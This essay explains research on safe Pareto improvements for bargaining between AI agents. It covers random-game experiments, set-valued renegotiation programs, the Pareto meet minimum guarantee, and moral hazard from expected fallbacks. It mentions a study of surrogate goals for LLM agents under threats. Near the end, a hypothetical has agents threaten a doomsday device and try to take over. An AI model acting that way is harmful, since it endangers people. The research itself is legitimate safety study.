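By both measures, changed instructions without payments are the easiest to agree on, and they also produce the fewest disputes. Payments lower both figures in every family. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that payments let the players redistribute gains, so one player's extra gain is the other's loss.

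Whether the choice is contested depends on what the players can agree on, as a Prisoner's Dilemma (not from the paper) shows. Suppose each player gets 0.4 if both defect and 0.7 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0.2. Both defect by default. If the players can only agree on a single outcome of the game, mutual cooperation is the only improvement, so they have nothing to argue about.

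With lotteries, Player 1 can ask for more. If a lottery has both players cooperate 40% of the time and only Player 1 defect the rest of the time, Player 1 gets 0.88 on average and Player 2 gets exactly 0.4. With payments, both can cooperate and Player 2 can pay Player 1 0.3, which raises Player 1's payoff to 1 and again leaves Player 2 with 0.4. Player 2 can make the same demands with the roles reversed.

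| What the players can use | Player 1's largest gain | Gain from mutual cooperation | Share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Lotteries | 0.48 | 0.30 | 62.5% |
| Payments | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |

Changed instructions are like the first row because they can only use outcomes the original game already contains. This probably explains why players who use them rarely disagree. Fixed agreements and token games allow lotteries, which a player can use to push the other's gain towards zero.

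The Nash solution is mutual cooperation in all three rows, and each player always gains 0.3 from it. The share falls by half because the most a player could gain has doubled. The percentages at the Nash solution are therefore lower because each player has more to gain by holding out for its favourite, not because compromise gives the players less. Giving in completely does become worse, since Player 2 gains 0.3 from Player 1's favourite in the first row and nothing in the other two.

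The figures also come from different sets of games. The 46% for changed instructions is an average over 759 games, and the 7% with payments is an average over 25,995, most of which weren't contested before. The drop therefore reflects both the effect of payments on a given game and the change in which games are counted. Comparing the 759 games with and without payments would separate the two.

In one respect, payments may make agreement easier. The four bargaining rules that Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared differed least for fixed agreements with payments and changed instructions with payments. The largest difference averaged 0.1 percentage points in both cases. Without payments, it averaged 5.8 points for fixed agreements and 4.6 for changed instructions. When the players divide a fixed total and neither is guaranteed any of it, all four rules give an equal split, provided the utilitarian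 rule breaks ties in favour of the player who gains less. Payments also give the egalitarian rule the common scale it requires, provided a payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer.

### Are payments worth the extra disputes?

With changed instructions, payments raise the share of games that have an SPI from 6.4% to 12.1%. But the share of all games in which both players want the same SPI falls from 6.2% to 4.7%. If every dispute ended in the default, the players would therefore adopt an SPI less often with payments than without.

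Suppose instead that the players settle a fraction s of their disputes, and that s is the same with and without payments. Payments then lead to more SPIs if

4.67 + 7.43s > 6.19 + 0.22s,

which holds when s is above about 21%. The players in the coordination experiments with unequal payoffs matched between 38% and 50% of the time, which would be enough. The comparison is rough, because those players had only two options while payments allow infinitely many divisions. The players could also agree to do without payments, but a player who expected to do well from them would have a reason to refuse.

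The same trade-off arises with a commitment that the experiments leave out, the most powerful one in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper. The players sell an outside investor a security that pays out when their game ends badly. In the earlier version of Chicken, without the extra action Concede, the total payoff is −18 if both players Dare and 6 otherwise. The players commit to carry out an outcome with a total of 6 whatever happens in the token game. If both choose the token for Dare, each still receives only −9, and the investor gets the remaining 24.

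In the randomised equilibrium, each player Dares with probability 1/6, so the security is worth 2/3 to an investor who expects this equilibrium. The players keep what the investor pays, which raises their expected total from 16/3 to 6. This method can produce an SPI in nearly every game, if an investor will buy the security and the sale doesn't change how the players play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players divide the price equally, but any division that gives neither player a negative amount would also be an SPI. One player could demand the whole price, and the players would then be dividing a fixed sum with neither guaranteed any of it.

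### How far random games resemble conflicts

Many of the uncontested games involve little conflict. In an m × m game with independent random payoffs, the same outcome is best for both players with probability 1/m², which averages about 4.1% over the seven sizes. Unless deleting dominated actions already leads the players to that outcome, agreeing on it is the SPI they both like best. Such games probably make up much of the column in which both players have the same favourite. The players in these games risk miscoordinating, but neither would have to give anything up to avoid it.

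For many of the others, an ordinary contract is enough. Fixed agreements are available in 7.5% of games, and ordinary token games provide an SPI in 9.0%. Since a fixed agreement is a token game with only one outcome, a fixed agreement could also improve about five sixths of the games with a token SPI. The Demand Game has no such agreement, so the contested games in the sample may be a poor guide to disputes like the one between the even SPI and the annexation SPI.

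The percentages also depend on the sizes of the games. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, show that dominated actions quickly become rare as both players get more actions. Their bounds imply that at least 72% of random 9 × 9 games have no dominated action, and that fewer than one in a thousand random 20 × 20 games has one. When no action is dominated, changed instructions and token games without payments can't do better than a fixed agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld chose 9 × 9 as the upper limit "essentially arbitrarily", partly because larger games seemed less interesting for this reason. Most kinds of SPI would be rarer still in a sample of larger games.

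This rarity needn't carry over to real conflicts. Someone who designs a weapon or a bargaining tactic usually leaves less harmful alternatives unused, and these are the dominated actions that changed instructions rely on. The players' payoffs are also related in real conflicts, whereas they are independent in the random games. When two countries dispute a territory, for example, one usually gains what the other loses. Such opposed interests would probably make disputes over SPIs more common.

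Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern in how often SPIs exist and how large they are when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution. They also tried a stronger test for dominated actions, which also deletes an action if a random mixture of others always does better. This made SPIs about 11% to 54% more common, depending on the kind of SPI. But both checks keep the payoffs independent.

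Results elsewhere in game theory suggest that the type of game matters. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues present programs for generating many types of game and find that the performance of game-solving algorithms varies widely between types. Repeating the SPI experiments with these types of game would show whether disputes are more common in games that resemble real conflicts.

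The experiments also leave out disputes between players who have different beliefs about the default. Both players always use the same probabilities and know how much the other would gain, so the results may understate how often players would disagree.

No players bargain in the study either, so it cannot show how often a dispute would prevent an SPI. The closest work with artificial agents, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), tests an earlier step. It used 101 scenarios to study whether language models can be made to respond to threats to burn money just as they would to threats to harm the person they represent. Additional training worked well, as did a procedure in which the model first translates the threat to burn money into an ordinary threat and then answers that in a separate conversation. Both did much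 better than a simple instruction. But the researchers chose the surrogate goal themselves, so the models never had to agree on one.

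## Announcing sets of acceptable improvements

Renegotiation programs improve on the default only if both name the same replacement for it. Focal points and bargaining rules make a match more likely but don't guarantee one. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the two sets overlap, the programs carry out an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player then gets at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a partial solution to the selection problem, because the players may still fail to agree on anything better.

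### From single replacements to sets

Their main example, the Scheduling Game, is the meeting problem from the first section. The players get these payoffs if their AI assistants choose the same slot, and 0 each otherwise.

| Slot both assistants choose | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each assistant insists on its own player's favourite slot, so by default there is no meeting. The players could add renegotiation functions that replace a failed meeting with slot 3. But if Player 1's function returns slot 1 and Player 2's returns slot 2, they still don't meet and both get 0, although each would prefer the other's slot to no meeting.

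A renegotiation function gives only one replacement for each outcome, so Player 1 can't use it to ask for slot 1 and settle for slot 3 if necessary. With a set, Player 1 can do both. Suppose Player 1's program accepts slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. It therefore accepts any outcome that gives Player 1 at most 3 and Player 2 at most 1. What happens next depends on Player 2's set:

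- Player 2's program may do the same with slot 2, accepting outcomes that give Player 1 at most 1 and Player 2 at most 3. The overlap then contains the outcomes that give each player at most 1, and the best of these is slot 3.
- Player 2's program may accept every improvement on a failed meeting. The overlap is then the whole of Player 1's set, and the best outcome in it is slot 1.

Player 1 can therefore try for slot 1 without losing the meeting if Player 2 refuses.

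### How the programs choose a replacement

The full procedure is called conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each program takes five steps:

1. Check whether the other program also uses the procedure. If it doesn't, respond as the default program would.
2. Work out the outcome that the two default programs would produce against each other.
3. Find both programs' sets of acceptable replacements for that outcome. Every replacement must be at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
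4. If the sets overlap, use a selection function to choose from the overlap. This is a rule that both programs share, and it must choose an outcome that nothing else in the overlap improves on. If the sets don't overlap, keep the default outcome.
5. Carry out one's own part of the result.

The procedure is conditional because a program's set may depend on how the other program chooses its set. Two programs that each needed the other's output first could run forever, so DiGiovanni and colleagues make the usual assumption for program games that all the programs finish.

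A fixed set would force Player 1 into an awkward choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with a diagram, but a numerical example also works. Suppose Player 1 bargains so hard that its program accepts only outcomes worth at most 2/3 to Player 2. The best of these for Player 1 is (2, 2/3), a lottery that picks slot 1 with probability 2/3 and no meeting otherwise. Player 1 is deciding whether to accept slot 3 as well.

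| Player 2's program accepts | Result without slot 3 in Player 1's set | Possible result with slot 3 in it |
|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes worth at most 1 to Player 1 | (1, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| Every improvement | (2, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

In the first row, adding slot 3 helps Player 2 without hurting Player 1. In the second, neither (2, 2/3) nor (1, 1) is better for both players, so the selection function might choose (1, 1), which would lower Player 1's payoff by 1. Player 1 therefore wants to accept slot 3 from the first program but not from the second, which is possible only if Player 1's set depends on the other player's program.

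### The payoff that the players can secure

The players can use lotteries, so the Pareto frontier of the Scheduling Game is the straight line from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Player 1's lowest payoff on this line is 1, at slot 2, and Player 2's is also 1, at slot 1. The payoff profile that combines these minimums, here (1, 1), is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from the economist Matthew Rabin.

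The PMM need not be efficient. In this game, both players would prefer a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth (2, 2). DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

To reach the PMM, each player adds certain outcomes to its set, called its Pareto meet projection. The projection starts from the outcome that the programs would otherwise reach. Player 1's projection of an outcome a contains every outcome b for which

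u₁(b) ≥ max(PMM₁, u₁(a)) and u₂(b) = max(PMM₂, u₂(a)).

In other words, Player 1 agrees to raise Player 2's payoff to Player 2's PMM payoff if it would otherwise be lower, but no further. Player 1's own payoff may rise by any feasible amount. Player 2's projection reverses the roles. The table gives examples from the Scheduling Game.

| Outcome otherwise reached | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Where they meet |
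|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2/3) | (2, 1) to (3, 1) | (2, 1) to (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The two projections always share the outcome in which each player gets the larger of its PMM payoff and its payoff in the outcome otherwise reached. So if both programs accept their projections, there is at least one outcome that both accept.

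### Why each player would add its projection

The main result, Theorem 3, concerns subjective equilibria, in which each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs about the other players' programs, but those beliefs may be wrong. If some player gets less than its PMM payoff in such an equilibrium, each player can replace its program with one that also accepts that player's projection and is otherwise the same. The new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and they give every player at least its PMM payoff. The theorem holds for any number of players.

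The proof compares Player 1's old and new programs against each program that Player 1 thinks Player 2 might use. It assumes for now that Player 2's program doesn't respond to the addition by refusing outcomes it would have accepted. There are three cases:

- Player 2's program accepts nothing in Player 1's projection. The overlap doesn't change, so neither does the result.
- Player 2's program accepts part of the projection, and the old programs would not have agreed on anything. The new overlap contains only outcomes from the projection, all at least as good for both players as the default.
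- Player 2's program accepts part of the projection, and the old programs would have agreed on some outcome. The overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the old agreement, so a suitable selection function won't make either player worse off.

Adding the projection therefore never makes Player 1 worse off, whatever probabilities it assigns to Player 2's possible programs. The same argument applies to Player 2. Suppose Player 1 accepts only slot 1 and Player 2 accepts only slot 2. If only Player 1 adds its projection, the sets still don't overlap, and Player 1 is no worse off. If Player 2 adds its projection too, the sets overlap at (1, 1) and the players meet in slot 3.

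The third case needs a transitive selection function. If such a function chooses x from the overlap, and the players then add only outcomes that are at least as good as x for both of them, it must now choose an outcome at least as good as x for both. Without transitivity, a player could lose by accepting more outcomes. Suppose the overlap contains (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 1), and the function chooses (1.5, 1.5). Player 2 then adds (1.5, 2), which Player 1 accepts. If the function switched to (3, 1), Player 2 would lose 0.5, so it would have a reason to leave (1.5, 2) out. Transitivity is not a demanding condition, since any function that maximises the players' total payoff and breaks ties consistently satisfies it.

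The argument so far shows that a player loses nothing by adding its projection, but not that the player will add it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players who expect the same payoff either way prefer to accept more outcomes. This assumption is barely needed in the Scheduling Game. Player 1 gains by accepting slot 3 whenever Player 2's program would accept it too and the players would otherwise miss the meeting. If Player 1 thinks there is any chance of this, it strictly prefers to accept slot 3.

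Even players who like larger sets have a reason to stop at the projection, because accepting outcomes outside it can lower their own payoff. Suppose Player 1 also accepts the coin toss worth (2, 2), and Player 2's program would have accepted slot 1, which is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2. Player 2 can now get 2 by refusing slot 1, which lowers Player 1's payoff from 3 to 2. By contrast, every outcome in Player 1's projection of a failed meeting gives Player 2 exactly 1, so Player 2 gains nothing by refusing the one that Player 1 likes best.

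Rabin had already connected the PMM with communication before a game. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he considered two ways for players to reason. In negotiated equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy exactly, apart from any randomisation, and both get at least their PMM payoffs in bargaining problems. Under negotiated rationalizability, the players may be wrong about each other, and these payoffs are not guaranteed. Subjective equilibrium is closer to the second case, where communication alone did not guarantee the PMM. Theorem 3 shows that the guarantee holds when players use programs that can read each other and their beliefs about punishment are restricted.

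In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the result, Macé and colleagues make a similar comparison with Yudkowsky's method for resisting unfair offers. His method also secures the PMM if everyone uses it, but he did not prove that each player would want to use it.

### If the other side punishes the offer

Theorem 3 makes two assumptions about punishment. The first is that programs that don't use the procedure respond to one that does in the same way they would respond to its default program. The second is that when both programs use the procedure and Player 1 adds its projection, Player 1 is certain that Player 2's set will either stay the same or grow only by additions from Player 1's projection.

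DiGiovanni and colleagues originally defended the second assumption by arguing that Player 2 has nothing to gain by punishing Player 1. The added outcomes never make Player 2 better off at Player 1's expense, compared with the result the programs would otherwise reach. But this comparison holds Player 2's set fixed, and the addition also changes what Player 2 gets if it bargains harder and fails.

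Suppose Player 1's program accepts the coin toss worth (2, 2). Player 2 can accept it too, or insist on slot 2 and hope that Player 1's program gives way to programs that insist. Let r be the probability that it does. Without slot 3 as a fallback, insisting is worth 3r to Player 2, which is more than 2 only if r is above 2/3. If Player 1 adds its projection, a failed attempt leads to slot 3 instead of no meeting. Insisting is then worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, which is more than 2 if r is above 1/2.

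| Player 2's estimate of r | Value of insisting, no fallback | Value of insisting, with fallback | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2 |

In the middle row, Player 2 does best with a program that insists on slot 2 if Player 1 offers the fallback and accepts the coin toss otherwise. Player 1 then gets 1 whether or not its program gives way, instead of the 2 it would have got from the coin toss. Adding the projection therefore lowers Player 1's payoff by 1, contrary to the second assumption.

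This is an example of a problem that DiGiovanni credits to Lukas Finnveden. The procedure offers the fallback to any program that uses it, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni now says the algorithm should be reworked. Theorem 3 still follows from its assumptions, but players have less reason to hold the beliefs it requires.

A possible repair is to make the fallback conditional. Player 1 would accept slot 3 only from a program that doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. In the example, Player 2 would have to accept the coin toss whenever it would have done so without the fallback. If it insisted on slot 2 instead, it would lose the fallback, and insisting would again be worth only 1.8. This repair looks straightforward to DiGiovanni, who hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally. The repair also requires Player 1's program to work out how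 Player 2's program would have behaved without the offer, which may be difficult outside an idealised program game.

The first assumption is open to a different objection. Players may worry that responding to every detail of a program would let others exploit them. They might therefore base their demands on something coarser, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. A player who refuses to use SPIs could then bargain harder against anyone who uses them, even though their default programs are unchanged.

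The theorem also assumes that both players know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds even if the choices aren't independent, but that this needs more checking.

### Agreeing on a selection function

The programs must share a selection function, the rule that DiGiovanni and colleagues compare to a programming language. They call agreeing on this function a pure coordination problem, meaning that the players need to choose the same one but don't care which.

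They support this by showing that the players can reach the same results with any selection function. Suppose the players' sets would produce outcome x under one function. Both players can replace their sets with one that contains only x. Then x is the only outcome in the overlap, so every selection function has to choose it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues then describe a way for players to agree on a selection function. Each player submits a program for every possible function. One player names a function, and the others say in turn which one they want. If everyone names the same function, the players use the corresponding programs. Otherwise, they use the default programs. Since the players should expect the same results under every function, nobody has a reason to reject the first proposal.

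The last step doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that the players could produce the same results under a different function if both adjusted their sets in the right way. Suppose both players of the Scheduling Game accept every improvement on a failed meeting. A function that favours Player 1 then chooses slot 1, and one that favours Player 2 chooses slot 2. Player 1 could protect itself from the second function by accepting only slot 1. But suppose Player 2 still accepts every improvement and thinks there is a 10% chance that Player 1 won't make this change. Player 2 then expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from the second function and only 1 from the first, so it has a reason to prefer the second.

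Indifference is therefore an assumption about how players expect each other to bargain. Macé and colleagues present it as such, and say it seems plausible that players would expect the others to be neither more nor less aggressive under a different function.

The guarantee depends less on the choice of selection function than the rest of the bargaining does. If the default is a failed meeting and each program accepts only its own projection, the overlap contains only (1, 1), so every selection function gives the same payoffs. The choice affects the gains above the PMM, which the players already have to bargain over.

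The players must still carry out the same version of the chosen outcome, as in the earlier example of three outcomes worth (1, 1). They could produce (1, 1) with slot 3, or with a lottery that picks slots 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each and no meeting otherwise. Macé and colleagues assume that the players fix one version for each payoff profile.

### How much remains in dispute

A failed meeting gives the players a total of 0, the PMM gives them 2, and every efficient outcome gives them 4. The guarantee therefore secures half of the surplus and leaves the other half in dispute. Each player is guaranteed one third of the most it could get.

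Using the same method again to divide the rest may hardly help the players, as Proposition 5 in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper shows. They could treat (1, 1) as the new default, announce new sets and continue for as many rounds as they liked. But in a wide class of bargaining problems, for any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave every player within that margin of its PMM payoff. This can happen even if both players gain in every round.

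These beliefs are optimistic. Suppose Player 1 expects Player 2 to make larger and larger concessions, until in the last round Player 2 offers almost everything Player 1 wants. Player 1's best strategy is then to concede only enough to keep the process going. If Player 2 expects the same of Player 1, both make tiny concessions. With four rounds and concessions of 0.025 in each, the Scheduling Game would go as follows.

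| | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | (0, 0) |
| After round 1 | (1.025, 1.025) |
| After round 2 | (1.05, 1.05) |
| After round 3 | (1.075, 1.075) |
| After round 4 | (1.1, 1.1) |

Each player ends with 1.1, although both had expected nearly 3 and a coin toss would have given each 2. The PMM is therefore the most that this kind of guarantee can provide without further assumptions about the players' beliefs.

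How much this is worth depends on the game. In Macé and colleagues' Costly War game, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, or fight a war in which each loses 50 in expectation. Each country gets 0 in the efficient outcome it likes least, because the other takes the whole territory. The PMM is therefore (0, 0). It saves the countries from the losses of war but doesn't guarantee either of them any of the territory.

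In the Demand Game with only its armed actions, the efficient outcomes run from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the PMM is again (0, 0), compared with (−3, −3) for war. Each country gains at least as much as it would by accepting the other's favourite SPI, and together they get three quarters of the possible benefit.

But (0, 0) is awkward to carry out in that game, because no peaceful outcome gives both countries 0. They could use a lottery in which both yield three quarters of the time and fight otherwise. This would still prevent three quarters of the wars, but it would be strange to agree on it when both countries could have had (1, 1). If they could commit to destroying some of their own payoff, as in one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, they could instead both yield and each give up 1.

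These examples seem unusually favourable compared with Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games. With two players, the efficient outcome that one player likes least is the other's favourite. A rough measure of what a guarantee like the PMM would secure is therefore the share of its largest gain that a player keeps at the other's favourite SPI. In the contested games, this share averaged about 15% for ordinary token games and less with payments, compared with a third in the Scheduling Game and three fifths in the armed Demand Game.

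### When the guarantee is empty

The PMM guarantee is useful only if conflict is worse for some player than that player's least favourite efficient outcome. In the example used to compare bargaining rules, conflict gave each player 0 and the frontier ran from (0, 4) to (6, 0). The PMM was therefore (0, 0), the same as the conflict payoffs, so the guarantee would have added nothing.

The guarantee is even weaker in Oesterheld and Conitzer's full Demand Game. Invading an unarmed rival gives a country the highest payoff in the game, so (5, −5) and (−5, 5) are both efficient, and the PMM is (−5, −5). War, at (−3, −3), is better than that for both countries. Every possible outcome satisfies the guarantee, because −5 is the lowest payoff in the game.

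The projections fail in the same way. Aliceland's projection of war contains outcomes that give Bobbesia exactly −3, because −3 is more than Bobbesia's PMM payoff. Bobbesia's projection contains outcomes that give Aliceland exactly −3. The only payoff profile in both is (−3, −3), so if each country accepts only its own projection, they still go to war or reach an equally bad outcome.

Counting only efficient outcomes that improve on the default doesn't help either, although it excludes (5, −5), which Bobbesia would never accept as a replacement for war. For example, a lottery could give Aliceland the desert peacefully 40% of the time and have Aliceland invade an unarmed Bobbesia 60% of the time. It is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 to Aliceland and 0.6 × (−5) = −3 to Bobbesia. This lottery is efficient, and Bobbesia is no worse off than in a war. A mirror-image lottery gives Aliceland −3.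 The lowest payoff that each country gets in any efficient improvement on war is therefore still −3.

Excluding dominated actions restores the guarantee. Going unarmed is strictly dominated in the Demand Game, and once it is excluded, no country can invade an unarmed one. This leaves the armed version from above, in which the PMM is (0, 0) and the countries secure three quarters of the benefit. Theorem 3 applies to this smaller game.

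But both countries must accept the exclusion. Aliceland may hope that Bobbesia will agree to the lottery worth (3.8, −3), because it is no worse for Bobbesia than war. If Aliceland also offers (0, 0), Bobbesia has a reason to refuse the lottery. The same reasoning stopped Player 1 from offering the coin toss in the Scheduling Game. The guarantee of (0, 0) therefore depends on both countries treating invasion as something neither would ever accept.

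Excluding every dominated action can also remove good outcomes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, Player 2's dominated action, Concede, gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Suppose the players can use lotteries but not payments.

| | Frontier | PMM | Best equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Concede | (5, 1) to (1, 5) | (1, 1) | 3 each |
| With Concede | (8, 0) to (1, 5) | (1, 0) | 10/3 each |

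Excluding Concede raises Player 2's guaranteed payoff from 0 to 1, but the players lose the chance to get 10/3 each. Player 1 has no reason to want the exclusion, because its guaranteed payoff is 1 either way and it would lose the chance to get 8. Here the players would have to bargain over which outcomes to include before they could calculate the PMM.

Payments between the players can remove the guarantee. If the players of the Scheduling Game can transfer any amount, they can divide the total of 4 in any way, including (10, −6). Every such division is efficient, so neither player has a lowest efficient payoff. If the players count only divisions that improve on a failed meeting, each player's lowest payoff is 0, which they get by default.

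## When the prospect of an improvement changes the original demands

The earlier calculations assumed that the countries demand the desert as often with an SPI as without one. The choice of SPI therefore mattered only in the one case in sixteen where there would have been war. But a country that expects something harmless to replace war has less reason to refrain from demanding the desert.

Even if an SPI itself raises nobody's demands, players who expect to use one may choose higher demands to begin with. DiGiovanni raises this concern in the research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Economists call this effect moral hazard. People who are insured against a loss, for example, may take less care to avoid it.

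### Demanding without the fear of war

The calculations below use Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs but do not come from their paper. Suppose that (1, 1) replaces war, and that whoever decides each country's demands knows this and cares about the real payoffs.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

As with the commissions in the first section, demanding then strictly dominates yielding, so both countries always demand and the result is (1, 1).

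The same happens if any other point (x, 2 − x) with x between 0 and 2 replaces war. Both countries demand, so Aliceland gets x and Bobbesia gets 2 − x. The choice of SPI then completely determines how the desert is divided.

This calculation drops the assumption that the countries play the new game as they would have played the original. That assumption follows from the isomorphism assumption only because the commissions value a clash of leaders at −3.

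The false payoff controls the commissions' demands, but not the parliaments' choice of commissions. A parliament that expects an SPI could appoint a commission known to be bold, when it would have appointed a more cautious one if war had still been possible. The bold commission might demand the desert in both games, as the isomorphism assumption requires. But the definition of an SPI compares Π(Γ′) with Π(Γ) for the same Π, and here the prospect of the SPI has changed Π.

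The original demands can change without anyone intending it. If parliaments dismiss commissions that lead them into war, and clashes no longer lead to war, bold commissions will stay in office longer.

The table shows how raised demands affect Aliceland's expected payoff. In the first column of figures, each country demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the randomised equilibrium.

| | Demands unchanged | Demands raised |
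|---|---|---|
| Chance that both demand the desert | 1/16 | 1 |
| (2, 0) replaces war | 17/16 | 2 |
| (1, 1) replaces war | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) replaces war | 15/16 | 0 |
| No agreement on an SPI | 3/4 | −3 |

Raised demands do no harm on average if the countries agree on the even SPI. But if they disagree, sixteen times as much is now at stake, and failing to agree makes war certain. Suppose each country either demands its favourite SPI or accepts the other's. The payoffs are then exactly the same as in the original Demand Game, so in the randomised equilibrium the countries gain nothing from having SPIs available.

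Accepting the other side's SPI also stops being safe. If Bobbesia accepts (2, 0) as the replacement for war, it gets 0, but it would have expected 3/4 without any SPI. Both countries do at least as well as before only if the replacement gives each of them at least 3/4. In effect, they are again negotiating an ordinary settlement. The two overconfident countries from the first section, which each expected 1.5 from the default, could not agree on one.

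Making war less destructive, without eliminating it, can even hurt both countries. Suppose that a double demand leads to a milder conflict worth y to each country, where y is between −3 and 0. If the rival demands with probability p, demanding is better than yielding when

p < 1/(1 − y).

In the symmetric equilibrium, each country demands with exactly this probability and expects a payoff of 1 − p.

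| Payoff from conflict | Chance that each country demands | Chance of conflict | Each country's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| −2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conflict becomes milder but so much more common that both countries lose. The last row replaces war with (0, 0), which is the PMM of the armed Demand Game. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the PMM is appealing because a fallback creates no perverse incentive if it is no better for the other side than conceding everything. This is true for a country that is certain its rival will demand, since it gets 0 whether it demands or concedes. But a country that thinks its rival might yield has more reason to demand if a failed demand leaves it no worse off than conceding.

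These figures assume that the countries reach the symmetric equilibrium, but the incentive doesn't depend on that. With a conflict payoff of −1, for example, a country should demand whenever it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to demand. In the original game, the threshold is 25%.

### Two conditions on the demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects players to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How they would make this condition precise is an open question, for which the Center has two candidates:

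- Participation independence: a player's demands are the same as if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: a player's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

A player can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. In the Center's example, a player demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't take part.

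The Demand Game shows why this matters. Suppose Aliceland has to fix its demand before it learns whether Bobbesia will take part in the even SPI. Let p be the probability that Bobbesia demands the desert, and e the probability that it takes part. For simplicity, suppose that these are independent. Yielding is worth 1 − p to Aliceland, and demanding is worth

2(1 − p) + p(e − 3(1 − e)) = 2 − 5p + 4ep.

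If p is 1/3 and Aliceland knows that Bobbesia won't take part, yielding is worth 2/3 and demanding is worth 1/3, so Aliceland yields. If Aliceland thinks there is an even chance that Bobbesia will take part, demanding is worth 1, so Aliceland demands. It has committed to this demand whatever Bobbesia does, which satisfies participation independence. But it chose the demand because it hoped for an SPI, which violates foreknowledge independence.

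| | Bobbesia's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Aliceland expects no SPI and yields | 4/3 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia takes part | 1/3 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia stays out | −1 |

Once Aliceland has fixed its demand, Bobbesia does better by joining the SPI. The Center argues for participation independence on this basis, since a player who joins an SPI with someone who satisfies participation independence is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. But Bobbesia would have done even better if Aliceland had never expected an SPI, and participation independence doesn't protect Bobbesia from the effect of that expectation.

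The Center finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage of this property is that a plan to use SPIs can't backfire by raising demands against players who turn out not to use them. In the example, if Bobbesia doesn't use the SPI, there is a one in three chance of a war that Aliceland would otherwise have avoided by yielding.

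Whether foreknowledge independence is necessary is still an open question. The Center calls its current formal definitions provisional. It wants to define both conditions more precisely and find realistic cases where the difference between them matters.

According to the Center, Baumann's idea of "threatener-neutrality" helped inspire foreknowledge independence. A surrogate goal is threatener-neutral if making threats remains as attractive as it was before. Baumann points out in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) that when the two sides are uncertain about each other, it can be hard to make a surrogate goal threatener-neutral while also ensuring that threats target it.

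For example, suppose a target gives in to 40% of ordinary threats, and a threatener thinks there is a 10% chance that the target will ignore every threat against its surrogate goal. Leaving aside the cost of carrying out threats, the threatener will switch to the surrogate goal only if it expects a target that honours the goal to give in more than 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, of the time. A target that would always have honoured its surrogate goal must therefore give in more often than before to make the threatener switch, which makes threatening it more profitable. Private information, which Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is a further difficulty, because the two sides may not know how attractive one kind of threat is compared with the other.

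### What renegotiation programs guarantee

The Center on Long-Term Risk divides participation independence into two requirements. First, a player's starting program must make the same demands as the program it would have chosen if the other side had not taken part. Second, applying the SPI must leave those demands unchanged, a requirement the Center calls demand preservation.

Renegotiation programs meet both requirements in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model. The players choose their programs independently, so one player's choice can't depend on whether the other renegotiates. A renegotiation program also leaves the bargaining to its default program whether or not the other side is willing to renegotiate, so that willingness doesn't lead it to raise its demands.

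In an example from the agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor agent. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but have both agents try to take over without a doomsday device instead of the second agent triggering one. Each agent makes the same demand whether or not the other's program renegotiates.

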